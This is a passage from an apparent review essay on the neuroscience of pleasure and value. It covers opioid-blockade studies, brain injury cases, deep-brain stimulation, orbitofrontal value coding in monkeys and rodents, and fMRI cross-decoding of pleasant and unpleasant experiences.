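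Other studies of taste and touch differ even on the direction of the effect. Anker and al'Absi (2025), in *Effects of opioid blockade on taste perception across smoking status*, found that naltrexone didn't change how pleasant sugar water tasted, whereas Eikemo and colleagues (2016) found that it made sweet drinks less pleasant. *Touch Perception Altered by Chronic Pain and by Opioid Blockade* reports that naloxone made touch about 10% more pleasant for healthy people. Stimulating opioid receptors hasn't given a clearer answer. In *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*, morphine had no detectable effect on people's facial reactions to being stroked.

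Inagaki, Hazlett and Andreescu (2019) studied the pleasure of company in *Naltrexone alters responses to social and physical warmth*. They asked friends and relatives of the volunteers to write affectionate messages to them, such as "You light up my entire world." The volunteers read these in a scanner, along with messages written to a stranger. Naltrexone reduced the response of the ventral striatum and the insula to the personal messages. Volunteers also felt slightly less connected to the people who had written to them when they took naltrexone, but the difference was not significant. Earlier experiments, in the laboratory and in daily life, did find a significant drop in feelings of connection.

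In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021) asked people separately how much they wanted and how much they liked everyday objects such as candles and batteries. The opioid blocker naltrexone reduced how much people wanted the objects but not how much they liked them.

| Study | Pleasure | People | Reported pleasure with opioids blocked | What else changed |
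|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchel and colleagues | Erotic pictures | 19 men in the main tests | Fell, most for nude pictures | Less activity in reward regions; less frustration |
| Mallik and colleagues | Favourite music | 15 | Fell from 6.33 to 5.78 out of 10 | Less smiling and less frowning |
| Mas-Herrero and colleagues | Music | 21 | No change | Weaker skin response than on oxycodone |
| Korb and colleagues | Chocolate milk, touch | 44 on the drug, 45 on placebo | No change | Less effort for milk |
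| Anker and al’Absi | Sweet taste | About 146 | No change | Some tastes seemed weaker to smokers |
| Inagaki and colleagues | Loving messages | 40 on the drug, 40 on placebo | No significant change | Less activity in ventral striatum and insula |
| Soutschek and colleagues | Everyday objects | 37 on the drug, 39 on placebo | No change | Wanting fell from 4.9 to 4.5 out of 10 |

Only the two smallest studies found a clear fall in reported pleasure. This doesn't refute the animal work, because naloxone in the accumbens hotspot didn't reduce rats' ordinary 'liking' for sugar either. Stimulating opioid receptors should be a better test, and oxycodone, which does this, didn't make music more enjoyable. But a pill reaches both hotspots and coldspots, where opposite effects might cancel out. So drugs that act on the whole brain are a poor test of whether small sites work in people as they do in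 rats.

Mas-Herrero and colleagues suggest that opioids change the body's 'liking' reaction without changing conscious pleasure. That is possible, but people also sweat when they are afraid, so a change in sweating doesn't by itself show a change in 'liking'. The theory could also become untestable if a fall in ratings counts as support and an unchanged rating counts as a sign of unconscious 'liking'.

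A more direct approach is to look for the brain's own opioids. Putkinen, Seppälä and colleagues (2025), in *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, injected 15 women with a radioactive tracer that attaches to free opioid receptors. Opioids released by the brain normally occupy some of these receptors, so less tracer binds. But more tracer bound in the ventral striatum, the OFC and elsewhere while the women listened to their favourite music. Within the music session, women who had more chills showed less binding in the right nucleus accumbens (r = −0.52), which would fit opioid release. Putkinen and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether music raised or lowered opioid activity overall. The study is evidence that music affects the opioid system, but it doesn't show whether opioids produce the pleasure.

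Music also fits badly with the other half of the animal account, in which dopamine drives 'wanting' but not 'liking'. This does hold for some human pleasures. Berridge and Kringelbach report that patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, enjoy sweet tastes as much as other people do. Drugs that interfere with dopamine can make people want cocaine less without making it less pleasant. But in an earlier experiment, Mas-Herrero's group found that dopamine drugs changed both the pleasure people reported from music and the number of chills. If musical pleasure depends on dopamine and the pleasure of sugar depends on opioids, the two have different chemistry. The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, though. Mallik and colleagues point out that people listening to music are always anticipating what comes next, which makes 'wanting' hard to separate from 'liking'.

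### Pleasure after large brain injuries

Brain damage can show which parts of the brain people can lose and still feel pleasure. In the 1950s surgeons performed lobotomies on thousands of patients, removing or disconnecting most of the prefrontal cortex. Berridge and Kringelbach write that these patients' judgement suffered but that they kept most of their pleasures, as far as anyone could tell. The same is true of people who lose similar areas to strokes, tumours or accidents. These are clinical impressions, so a moderate loss of pleasure could easily have gone unnoticed.

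In 2012 Antonio Damasio and colleagues described a patient with even greater damage, who had lost the OFC, the front of the insula and neighbouring areas, as well as the hippocampus and the amygdala. The patient still reacted normally to favourite people and to frightening syringes, and said while playing games with the researchers, "I have a strong feeling of happiness, that we are here together." In brain scans, activity in part of the OFC tracks enjoyment more closely than activity in most other regions, yet this patient could apparently enjoy company without it.

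Children with hydranencephaly are born with almost no cerebral cortex. Björn Merker observed that a familiar adult can lead such children from smiling to giggling to excited laughter. Shewmon and colleagues described a six-year-old boy who had no brain tissue in front of the thalamus except small remnants of the temporal lobes. He smiled when people spoke to him and giggled when they played with him. They judged that his reactions to people were much more intense than his reactions to favourite toys and music, and different in kind. This is slight evidence that pleasures can differ in kind as well as amount even with almost no cortex.

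It is hard to know what these children feel. *Can they Feel?* (Graham, 2018) discusses patients diagnosed as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. Their hearts may beat faster in response to a painful stimulus, but this can happen without awareness, so it isn't good evidence of pain. But 17% to 19% of these patients can change their brain activity on request, for instance by imagining playing tennis, although they show no sign of awareness at the bedside. Behaviour can therefore lead us to overestimate or underestimate a patient's awareness. A child's laughter that builds during a game with a familiar adult is harder to dismiss as a reflex than a faster heartbeat, but it still isn't a report of pleasure.

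The boy's case also raises a difficulty about the ventral pallidum, the one hotspot that rats seem to need for normal 'liking'. If Shewmon's description is accurate, the boy probably had no ventral pallidum either. Rats that lose the same structures show 'disgust' at sugar, yet this boy giggled. A brain that develops without these structures may organise itself differently from one that loses them later. Or the pallidum may be necessary for enjoying food but not company, which would count against a shared pleasure mechanism.

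There is little direct evidence from adults. In 2006 Miller and colleagues described a man with damage to the globus pallidus, which adjoins the ventral pallidum, on both sides of the brain. He lost his cravings for drugs and no longer enjoyed alcohol. This looks like the rat result, but because he lost both craving and enjoyment, the case doesn't show which of them the area supports.

A single case like this is weak evidence that an area is necessary. Injuries rarely stop at the edge of one structure, and people with serious brain damage have other reasons to be unhappy. Doctors usually have no measurements of what the patient enjoyed beforehand, and they are more likely to publish a striking case than a dull one. Researchers would need to compare a series of patients with pallidal damage to patients with equally large injuries elsewhere. One patient who keeps a pleasure can be more informative.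 If an area is completely gone and the patient still enjoys company, people can enjoy company without that area, although other tissue may have taken over its function.

### Electrodes that people keep switching on

In the 1950s and 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes deep in the brains of psychiatric patients and gave some of them a button to switch on the current. The most famous patient, known as B-19, was a young man with depression, suicidal thoughts and a drug problem. Heath was also trying to change B-19's sexual orientation, a purpose now recognised as unethical. B-19 pressed the button avidly. Heath reported that the current gave the young man feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth, along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate.

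Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that the current gave B-19 much pleasure. They point out that Heath never quoted him as saying it felt good or described him showing any sign of enjoyment. The current made him want sex and more of the current, but didn't satisfy him as sex might have done. They think the electrode produced 'wanting', as similar electrodes did in rats.

For B-19 this is partly an argument from silence, since Heath may have been summarising what his patient told him. More recent cases are better evidence. Schlaepfer and colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens in people with depression and reported no 'liking' effects. The patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. When it came on, one man remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited the cathedral, and he went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed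 twelve years earlier.

Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that strong 'wanting' can make everything seem attractive, and that people may mistake this for pleasure. This could explain why someone would keep pressing the button even if the current gives no pleasure. Strong 'wanting' can also become unpleasant. Another patient, with an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, at first acted as if she were in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. She then went on a clothes-buying binge. With continued stimulation, she became tense and hostile and believed that her sons were plotting to take her money.

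Patients can also press a button for relief. Kringelbach has seen electrodes in other parts of the brain greatly reduce chronic pain. He and Berridge accept that some electrodes may produce real pleasure, and they would like more studies of what patients feel. The published cases show that how eagerly someone presses a button is a poor measure of how much they enjoy it, but they don't rule out that some electrodes produce pleasure.

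### Where pleasure is produced and what it is worth

The injuries make it unlikely that pleasure generally depends on the prefrontal cortex, and they suggest that deeper brain structures can produce at least some pleasures without it. They don't show that any one site is necessary for every pleasure.

If researchers did find such a site, and people who lost it stopped caring about anything, this would show that people need a working pleasure system to care about things, but not that pleasure is the only thing they care about. People under general anaesthetic don't care about anything either, but that doesn't mean being awake is all people value. Similarly, the man in Cologne who said he wanted to see the cathedral may have expected to enjoy it, but it doesn't follow that enjoyment was all he wanted.

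Lobotomy patients reportedly kept their pleasures but lost some of their judgement. Most people would think this loss serious. An ethical hedonist can agree, arguing that people with poor judgement end up with less pleasure over their lives. A pluralist can say that being able to run your own life is also worth having for its own sake.

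## Orbitofrontal neurons and choices between goods

Damasio's patient could apparently enjoy company without an OFC. Many neuroeconomists think the region instead lets an animal compare goods of different kinds. Their evidence, mostly from monkeys choosing between juices, bears on whether the brain has a single scale for choice, but not directly on whether pleasures share a mechanism.

### What a drop of juice is worth

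In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the experiment that set off much of this work. They offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts and recorded from single neurons in the OFC. The monkey looked at a central point while the offers appeared on either side, then chose by looking at one of two targets. Suppose a monkey chooses one drop of juice A over two drops of juice B, chooses five drops of B over one of A, and picks each about half the time when offered one drop of A or three of B. The experimenters can then express the value of any offer in drops of B by counting each drop of A as three.

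Monkeys aren't perfectly consistent, so researchers fit a curve to several hundred choices. The version in Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, is, leaving out a term for the order of the offers:

P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A))

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer, and Φ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the expression in brackets is zero. That happens when q_B / q_A = exp(−a₀/a₁), which is the relative value of the two juices, 3 in the example. The larger a₁ is, the less noisy the monkey's choices are and the more sharply it switches from A to B as the amount of B grows. An experimenter who interferes with the brain can therefore change what a monkey prefers, how consistently it chooses, or both.

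Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three types of cell that the original experiment found:

- **Offer value** cells track the value of one particular juice on offer, whether or not the monkey chooses it.
- **Chosen value** cells track the value of whatever the monkey chooses.
- **Chosen juice** cells fire at one rate when the monkey chooses A and at another when it chooses B, regardless of the amount.

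For the monkey in the example, the cells should track the following quantities, with values in drops of B:

| Offer | Usual choice | Offer value of A | Offer value of B | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 2 B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 1 A or 3 B | Either | 3 | 3 | 3 | A or B |
| 1 A or 5 B | B | 3 | 5 | 5 | B |
| 2 A or 3 B | A | 6 | 3 | 6 | A |

If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of A and three of B, a chosen value cell should fire equally whichever the monkey takes, although the two drinks taste different and one is three times as large. In a monkey that is indifferent between one drop of A and two of B, the same type of cell should fire equally for those two amounts instead. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also tested other explanations of the firing, such as the difference between the two values or their total, but the three variables in the list explained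 it significantly better. The firing did not depend on which side a juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes.

Later experiments found that OFC neurons also respond to how likely the juice is to arrive, how long the monkey must wait and how hard it must work. Watson and Platt let male macaques choose between juice alone and a different amount of juice with a picture of another monkey. The males gave up some juice to look at the hindquarters of females, and OFC neurons tracked the value of the combined offer, as inferred from these choices. This is better evidence for a common scale than choices between juices, because a drink and a picture have so little in common. However, these experiments cover only a tiny fraction of the things that monkeys choose between, and even less of what people choose between.

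Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also found that cells tracking the value of apple juice did so in the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water, which they call menu invariance. Economists call preferences transitive if, for example, someone who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon also prefers lobster to salmon, an example from the Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007). If every good has one number that doesn't depend on the alternatives, and the animal always chooses the good with the larger number, its preferences must be transitive. But transitive choices don't show that an animal assigns such numbers, because a monkey with only a fixed ranking of juices would also choose transitively.

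### Shifting a choice with electric current

These recordings show only correlations. To test whether the cells affect choices, Ballesta and colleagues (2020) passed current through the central OFC of monkeys choosing between two offers shown one after the other. The current changed choices in a direction they could predict from how offer value cells work.

The prediction depends on *range adaptation*. An offer value cell fires in proportion to value, but its firing rates adjust to span the range of values currently available. Suppose offers of A run from 0 to 4 units of value and offers of B from 0 to 10, and that the cells for each juice fire between 0 and 20 times a second. Two extra spikes a second amount to 0.4 units for A but 1 unit for B. So a current that adds the same number of spikes to both sets of cells should push the monkey towards the juice with the wider range. The current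 had this effect, most strongly at 50 microamps. A confused or distracted monkey would have no reason to favour that juice, so this is good evidence that activity in the OFC can influence a choice by altering values.

In the 2022 study, Ballesta and colleagues lowered the current to between 5 and 15 microamps. Over 91 sessions with two monkeys, they applied it during either the first offer or the second. Stimulation during the first offer had no detectable effect on how consistently the monkeys chose. Stimulation during the second made their choices noisier, while the relative value of the juices stayed about the same. A monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, so Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the comparison without changing what each offer was worth. The monkeys didn't make more errors or respond more slowly, which suggests that they hadn't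 lost interest.

Choices became noisier at currents of 5 to 15 microamps and at 125, but not at 25 or 50, which is hard to explain. Ballesta and colleagues suggest that very weak currents mainly excite inhibitory neurons, whereas moderate ones excite other cells too, which restores the balance. That could be right, but they didn't test it. They also accept that other brain areas may take part in the comparison.

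### Choosing without the OFC

Gardner and colleagues found that silencing the medial OFC did not disrupt the choices of six rats between food pellets in flavours such as bacon, banana and chocolate. On average the rats treated one pellet of the flavour they preferred as worth 1.65 of the other, whether the medial OFC was working or silenced. The experiment would have detected a change of about a tenth. If the OFC were the only place where the brain calculates value, silencing it should have severely disrupted the rats' choices.

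They also checked whether the rats' exchange rates were consistent with each other. If one bacon pellet is worth two grape pellets, and one grape pellet is worth one and a half chocolate pellets, then one bacon pellet should be worth three chocolate pellets. This test is stricter than transitivity because it constrains magnitudes as well as order. The rats' choices roughly met this condition, and silencing the medial OFC made no difference. So the rats behaved as though they had a scale with magnitudes, but they didn't need the medial OFC to use it.

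Kuwabara and colleagues found that mice chose erratically without a functioning lateral orbital area. Gardner's group had earlier silenced the same area in rats and had not seen this effect. Kuwabara and colleagues object that the silencing may have been weaker during the choices, because the light-sensitive protein takes weeks to build up and Gardner's group tested choices before running the control task that showed the silencing worked. This objection has less force against the study of the medial OFC, where silencing began seven or eight weeks after the injection and no effect emerged over the next eight weeks.

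A possible weakness of the mouse experiment is that silencing the orbital cortex could have interfered with nearby areas that process smell. The mice learned about the offers by smell, as each drink had its own odour and, for most of the animals, a stronger odour meant a larger amount. Kuwabara and colleagues can't completely rule out this interference, but the mice didn't choose at random with the orbital cortex silenced. Most fell back on simple habits, such as favouring one side or basing each choice on the previous one.

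Padoa-Schioppa co-wrote the mouse study and the stimulation studies in monkeys, and Gardner's group produced both negative results in rats. The two groups could learn a lot by running a joint experiment with the same animals, task and method of silencing.

Mice and monkeys may also differ. Kuwabara and colleagues recorded cells in mice that resemble the three types in monkeys, except that they respond to sides instead of juices. A typical offer value cell tracked the value of whichever drink was offered on the same side as the cell's hemisphere. Researchers also disagree about how well the rodent OFC matches the primate OFC. Kuwabara and colleagues treat the lateral orbital area of mice as the counterpart of the central OFC in monkeys, whereas Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had earlier wondered whether the anatomical match was poor.

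In monkeys, the central OFC matters most when the worth of a food has just changed. In a standard test, a monkey learns that one object goes with a food it prefers and another with a food it likes less. The experimenter then lets it eat its fill of the food it prefers. A normal monkey switches to the other object, but a monkey with damage to the central OFC usually keeps choosing the object that goes with the food it is full of. Damage to the medial or lateral parts doesn't have this effect.

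But monkeys with OFC damage learn which objects bring reward as well as healthy ones do, and they remember what they learned before the damage. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, treats this as evidence against the view that the OFC represents value, since learning what an option is worth seems to require representing its worth. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai draw nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same experiments. They think the spared abilities show that the damage disrupts the calculation of values and little else.

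Padoa-Schioppa answers the learning results by arguing that value for learning and value for choice are different things, and that monkeys in the juice experiments have finished learning. This is reasonable, but basic preferences between foods also survive damage to the central OFC, and these are hard to describe as anything other than value for choice. Monkeys with this damage must get their preferences from somewhere else in the brain.

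Evidence from people fits the value theory better. Camille and colleagues asked patients with OFC damage to choose between combinations of foods, and the patients broke transitivity significantly more often than people without such damage. The injuries were usually large, so the study can't show which part of the OFC matters.

Other areas also carry value signals. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (Stott and Redish, 2015) compares recordings from monkeys and rats in which value signals appeared in the ventral striatum before they appeared in the frontal cortex. Researchers have even found effects of reward in the visual cortex. Stott and Redish note that if several systems each calculate value, the brain must either keep them in agreement or settle conflicts between them. Gardner and colleagues likewise think that parallel circuits support choice, and that the OFC may be indispensable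 only when options are new or changing quickly. An animal could then choose on a consistent scale in familiar situations without storing that scale in any one place.

### A map with values on it

A rival theory from the early 2010s is that the OFC represents the structure of the task an animal is doing. Barack gives the example of someone waiting to cross a road. Standing on the south pavement is one state. Stepping out leads to the north pavement with probability 0.6 and to hospital with probability 0.4, while waiting keeps the person on the south pavement. On this theory, the OFC represents such states and the transitions between them, including states the animal can't see and must infer.

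This accounts for some findings that the value theory does not easily explain. Neurons in the monkey OFC signal which rule is in force, for example whether to stay with the last target or shift to the other one. A rule describes how the task works and is neither good nor bad in itself. Monkeys with OFC damage learned more slowly and switched less often in a card-sorting task where the rule kept changing.

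The theory can also accommodate the monkey that keeps choosing a food after eating its fill of it. Task state theorists treat value as one component of the states the OFC represents. In their view, a monkey without the central OFC can't update its representation of the food to reflect that it is now full, so it relies on older preferences stored elsewhere.

The evidence from brain damage is mixed, however. The theory explains why animals with OFC damage struggled in early studies when a rewarded and an unrewarded object swapped roles, since the animals would be treating two states as one. In recent lesion studies, monkeys had no such difficulty. Baxter and colleagues also gave monkeys with extensive OFC damage a task with hidden states. To earn rewards, a monkey had to pick items from one group of pictures four times in a row, then one from another group, with nothing on the screen to show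 which group a picture belonged to or where the monkey was in the sequence. The damaged monkeys did as well as healthy ones. The hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex also represent task states, and may be enough on their own.

Knudsen and Wallis have proposed a compromise in which other areas hold the map and the central OFC sets or updates the values on it. This would explain why damage does most harm just after a value has changed and little once an animal knows the task. Murray and colleagues found that silencing the back of the central OFC while a monkey ate its fill stopped the monkey from adjusting its later choices, but silencing the same area after the meal did not. Silencing the front had this effect only after the meal. The back may therefore update a food's value, and the front may retrieve it when the monkey chooses.

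If the task state theory were right, the brain might still have a single scale for choice, since the values on the map could all be in the same units. But we would have to give up the idea that the OFC exists to calculate those values.

### Can an animal choose without values?

A more radical objection is that the brain may not usually compute value at all. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that a brain can put goods on a common scale of value when it has to. But they argue that it normally chooses in other ways, and that most experiments can't distinguish those ways from choosing by value.

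Part of their case is that many other things rise and fall with value, including attention, arousal and how vigorously an animal moves. Even cells that only identified the options could look like value cells if an experiment had few options. If a cell responds to three rewards in an arbitrary order of strength, its firing rises or falls steadily with value in two of the six possible orders, so a third of such cells would appear to track value by chance. This worry is less serious for the juice experiments, which use many amounts of each juice and can check whether a cell's response to one drop of A matches its response to three of B.

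Value cells should also respond the same way to an option whatever else is available. Hayden and Niv point to a 1999 experiment in which OFC neurons fired weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. They see this as a sign of relative preference, which the brain could have only after comparing the options. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute it to range adaptation. When the best reward is no longer available, the same firing rates cover a smaller range of values, so a middling reward produces more firing although it is worth the same.

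If cells adapt to the range of values on offer and nothing corrects for it, the animal's preferences should shift whenever the range does. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that they don't, and concludes that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. The firing of an offer value cell therefore does not represent value on a fixed scale, and can be converted into a value only with information about the current range.

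An animal could choose without assigning each option an overall value by using shortcuts. Someone looking for a flat might compare the rents, take the cheaper flat if the difference is large, and consider size only if it isn't. A swarm of bees chooses a new home by an even rougher method. Each scout checks only three or four of the roughly twenty features that matter, and does so inaccurately. It then signals how good the site seemed, and scouts gather support for their sites until one site wins. A researcher who recorded the scouts' signals would find that they correlated with the quality of the sites, although no bee had worked out any site's overall value.

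Another way is to learn directly which actions to take. In an *actor-critic* algorithm, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the critic estimates how much reward to expect in a situation. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than expected and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor's tendencies to choose them might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The agent behaves perfectly, but anyone who read those tendencies as values would wrongly conclude that the fourth action was worthless, even though it brings as much juice as the third.

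Directly learned habits of this kind suit animals that have made the same choices for weeks, as the rats in Gardner's experiment had. But learning them still requires some common scale. The critic has to compute whether an outcome was better than expected, and when outcomes differ in kind, it has to add the value of juice to that of pictures and subtract effort. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that such models presuppose a common currency for rewards, though not necessarily a consistent or transitive one. This is compatible with Sripada's weaker version of the claim, in which the scale operates only during learning.

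Their last argument is that researchers infer value from choices, so cells that track value perfectly will also track preference perfectly. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a case in which an animal preferred one thing although another was worth more to it, but they can measure worth only by what the animal prefers. Experimenters can make people prefer a snack just by drawing their attention to it, and activity in the OFC changes too. A value theorist can answer that the snack has become more valuable to them, but if every change in choice counts as a change in value, value no longer explains why people choose as they do.

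That is a fair warning, but scientists measure many things only through their effects. They usually test such a measurement by predicting an effect that played no part in it. Ballesta and colleagues did this when they used the cells' adaptation to the range of offers to predict which juice would gain from the bias they produced with current. It is less clear why learned habits or shortcuts would produce the same bias.

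Hayden and Niv suggest another test. An animal learns that one picture promises 0.1 millilitres of juice and another promises 0.2. It then sees two 0.1 pictures together for the first time. Cells that track value should respond to the pair much as they do to the 0.2 picture, whereas cells that identify pictures should not. The test works even if the second 0.1 millilitres is worth less than the first, because the total is the same in both cases. When they wrote, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried it.

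### Recordings since 2025

Newer experiments offer some support to each side. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, showed monkeys options whose good and bad features appeared as separate pictures, and tracked where the animals looked. OFC neurons responded to the value of the feature the monkey was attending to, regardless of the option's other features. In a commentary, *Compare first, evaluate later*, Hayden (2025) argues that the brain compares options feature by feature before it has an overall value for either, the reverse of the order neuroeconomists have assumed.

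The finding need not contradict the juice experiments. Ballesta and colleagues showed monkeys coloured squares whose colour indicated the type of juice and whose number indicated the amount, so the monkeys took in both at once. Perkins and Rich separated the features, which may encourage an animal to compare them one at a time. If so, whether OFC cells combine features into one value may depend on how the options are presented. People learn separately about the features of most things they choose between, such as jobs and flats.

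Support for a single scale has come from outside the OFC. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, tested two macaques on the continuity axiom, a rule from economic theory. For three gambles, with A the best, B in the middle and C the worst, the axiom requires some probability p at which the animal is indifferent between B and a mixture that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A counts as 1 and C as 0, the value of B is p, so the method gives magnitudes and not just a ranking. The monkeys' choices followed the axiom. When they viewed the same kinds of cue without having to choose, amygdala neurons responded equally to cues that the monkeys valued equally. This makes it harder to argue that the signals only reflect a choice in progress, though the experimenters still had to infer the monkeys'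 values from their choices.

Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, addressed another objection, that sorting cells into distinct types is artificial because most frontal neurons respond to a mixture of things. Earlier recordings in mice had suggested that values compete in layer 5, one of the deeper layers of the cortex. Livi and colleagues repeated the analysis without assuming that each cell tracks only one variable, and found much the same circuit organisation. In recent work, Battista and colleagues, value theorists who built a computer model from the three cell types, note that researchers are still working out what the OFC and neighbouring areas each contribute.

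### What is chosen and what is enjoyed

*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* points out that economists use "subjective value" to describe what a person chooses, not how pleasant it consciously seems. Hayden and Niv add that a measure based on preference captures only the 'wanting' side of value. When a male macaque gives up juice to look at a picture, the trade shows how strongly the picture attracts him, but not whether he enjoys it more than the juice or simply finds it hard to resist.

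Other evidence from the OFC doesn't settle whether its neurons follow wanting or liking. When a monkey has drunk its fill of a juice, OFC neurons respond less to the smell that goes with it, but by then the monkey probably both wants the juice less and enjoys it less. Drugs in one part of the rat OFC increase 'liking', so the region can affect pleasure, but nobody has shown that this effect depends on the cells that track value during choices.

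Researchers could test whether OFC neurons follow 'wanting' or 'liking' by injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens of rats, which increases their 'wanting' for sugar but not their 'liking'. If the rats then gave up more of another food to get the sugar, and OFC neurons responded to the sugar as if it had become more valuable, the neurons would be following how much the rats wanted the sugar, not how much they enjoyed it.

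## Brain imaging of different pleasures and displeasures

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so they mostly study human pleasures with functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. fMRI gives far less detail than an electrode, but people in a scanner can taste chocolate, listen to music or win money, and say how pleasant each experience is.

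### The same regions for many pleasures

Berridge and Kringelbach describe a network shared by different pleasures that includes parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, insula and cingulate cortex, and often the nucleus accumbens, ventral pallidum and amygdala. They think the overlap is much greater than most people would guess from how different food, music and friendship feel.

As people tire of a food, activity falls in the mid-anterior OFC, slightly forward of the middle. In an experiment described in *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, people drank tomato juice until they wanted no more. The OFC's response to tomato juice fell to zero, but its response to chocolate milk did not. When people filled up on chocolate milk instead, the opposite happened. Other studies have linked the mid-anterior OFC to orgasm, drugs and music.

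Even within the OFC, the overlap is incomplete. Activity in the medial part doesn't fall when people are full, so Berridge and Kringelbach think this part tracks the value of rewards and is less closely tied to pleasure. Money also tends to activate areas further forward than taste does.

### Why overlap doesn't prove a shared code

An fMRI scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, often two or three millimetres across, and each measurement averages over tens of thousands of neurons. If some neurons in a voxel respond only to food and others only to music, the voxel will be active for both. Activity in the same voxel therefore doesn't show that the same neurons respond to food and music.

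Pleasant and unpleasant experiences can be hard to tell apart on a brain scan for the same reason. In the monkey OFC, neurons that respond more to rewards lie beside neurons that respond more to unpleasant events, such as a puff of air, and neurons that respond to both. Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals*, found signs of a similar mixture in people. Sixteen people viewed 128 pictures and rated separately how positive and how negative each one made them feel. In about three-quarters of the OFC tissue that responded to valence, activity rose with both ratings, so the amount of activity there couldn't show whether a picture was pleasant or unpleasant.

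The pattern across voxels may still distinguish them. Suppose a pleasant picture produces activity of 5, 3 and 4 in three neighbouring voxels, and an unpleasant one produces 3, 5 and 4. The average is 4 both times, but the patterns differ, perhaps because the first voxel contains more neurons that respond to pleasant things. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, can learn this difference.

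However, a classifier that sorts pictures into pleasant and unpleasant may have learned something true only of pictures. Researchers therefore use *cross-decoding*, training the classifier on one kind of experience and testing it on another. If a classifier trained on pictures can also tell pleasant tastes from unpleasant ones, the two kinds of experience must have something in common in the brain.

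Brain activity shared by different pleasures need not represent pleasure. *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* reports that a taste and the matching smell produce related patterns in the insula when the smell reaches the nose from the mouth. These patterns represent the flavour rather than how pleasant it is. If all the experiences in a study are rewards, a classifier that finds a common pattern may only be detecting their salience, meaning how strongly they draw attention.

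### Pictures, tastes, sights and sounds

Chikazoe and colleagues compared the activity patterns for every pair of pictures, more than 8,000 in all. If a region represents valence, two pictures that people find equally pleasant should produce similar patterns there, even if one shows a puppy and the other a beach. Patterns in the OFC matched this prediction best. Patterns in the early visual cortex mostly reflected simple visual features, and patterns on the underside of the temporal lobe mostly reflected whether a picture showed something living.

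They then compared pictures with tastes. The underside of the temporal lobe had a valence code for pictures only, and the front of the insula had one for tastes only. The medial and lateral OFC each had a code that applied to both pictures and tastes and ran continuously from unpleasant to pleasant. This shared code is much better evidence for a common scale of pleasantness than overlapping activity is.

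Patterns in the OFC could also predict what one person felt from other people's scans. But *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect* (Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues, 2016) reports that these predictions were only 5.6% better than chance. Lindquist and colleagues also point out that valence and arousal are correlated in the standard set of pictures that Chikazoe's group used, so some of the apparent valence code may reflect arousal.

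*Representations of modality specific affective processing* (2014) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about pictures and sounds. Patterns of activity across the whole brain reflected valence within each sense but not across the two, possibly because feelings were incidental to the task, whereas Chikazoe's participants rated their feelings after every picture. The brain may put experiences on a common scale mainly when people are evaluating them. A whole-brain analysis could also miss a common code confined to a small region.

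Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, looked for a common code for the value of options that people saw or heard. On each trial, 26 people chose between a certain 10 shekels and a lottery, such as a 45% chance of 50 shekels. The details of the lottery appeared on a screen or came through headphones. Shuster and Levy used each person's choices to estimate the subjective value of a lottery:

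V = p × x^α

Here p is the chance of winning, x is the amount, and α describes the person's attitude to risk, where a value below 1 means that they avoid it. The average α was about 0.6 whether people saw or heard the lotteries. For someone with an α of 0.6, a certain 10 shekels has a value of about 4.0 and a 45% chance of 50 shekels has a value of about 4.7, so this person would usually take the lottery.

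Shuster and Levy trained a classifier to tell high-value lotteries from low-value ones using brain activity from when people saw them, and tested it on activity from when people heard them. They also did the reverse. The classifier was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, when it used activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower inner part of the frontal lobe, which overlaps the medial OFC.

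The 59% accuracy is probably an overestimate, because Shuster and Levy averaged only over voxels where the classifier had already done significantly better than chance, and some of those results will have been luck. Classifiers did about as well in parts of the amygdala, the insula, the thalamus and even the cerebellum, so the vmPFC isn't special in this respect. More importantly, every reward was money. People who read "50" and people who hear "fifty" understand the same number, so the result doesn't show that money and music share a code. Participants also couldn't lose money in the lotteries, so the classifier may have been detecting salience rather than value.

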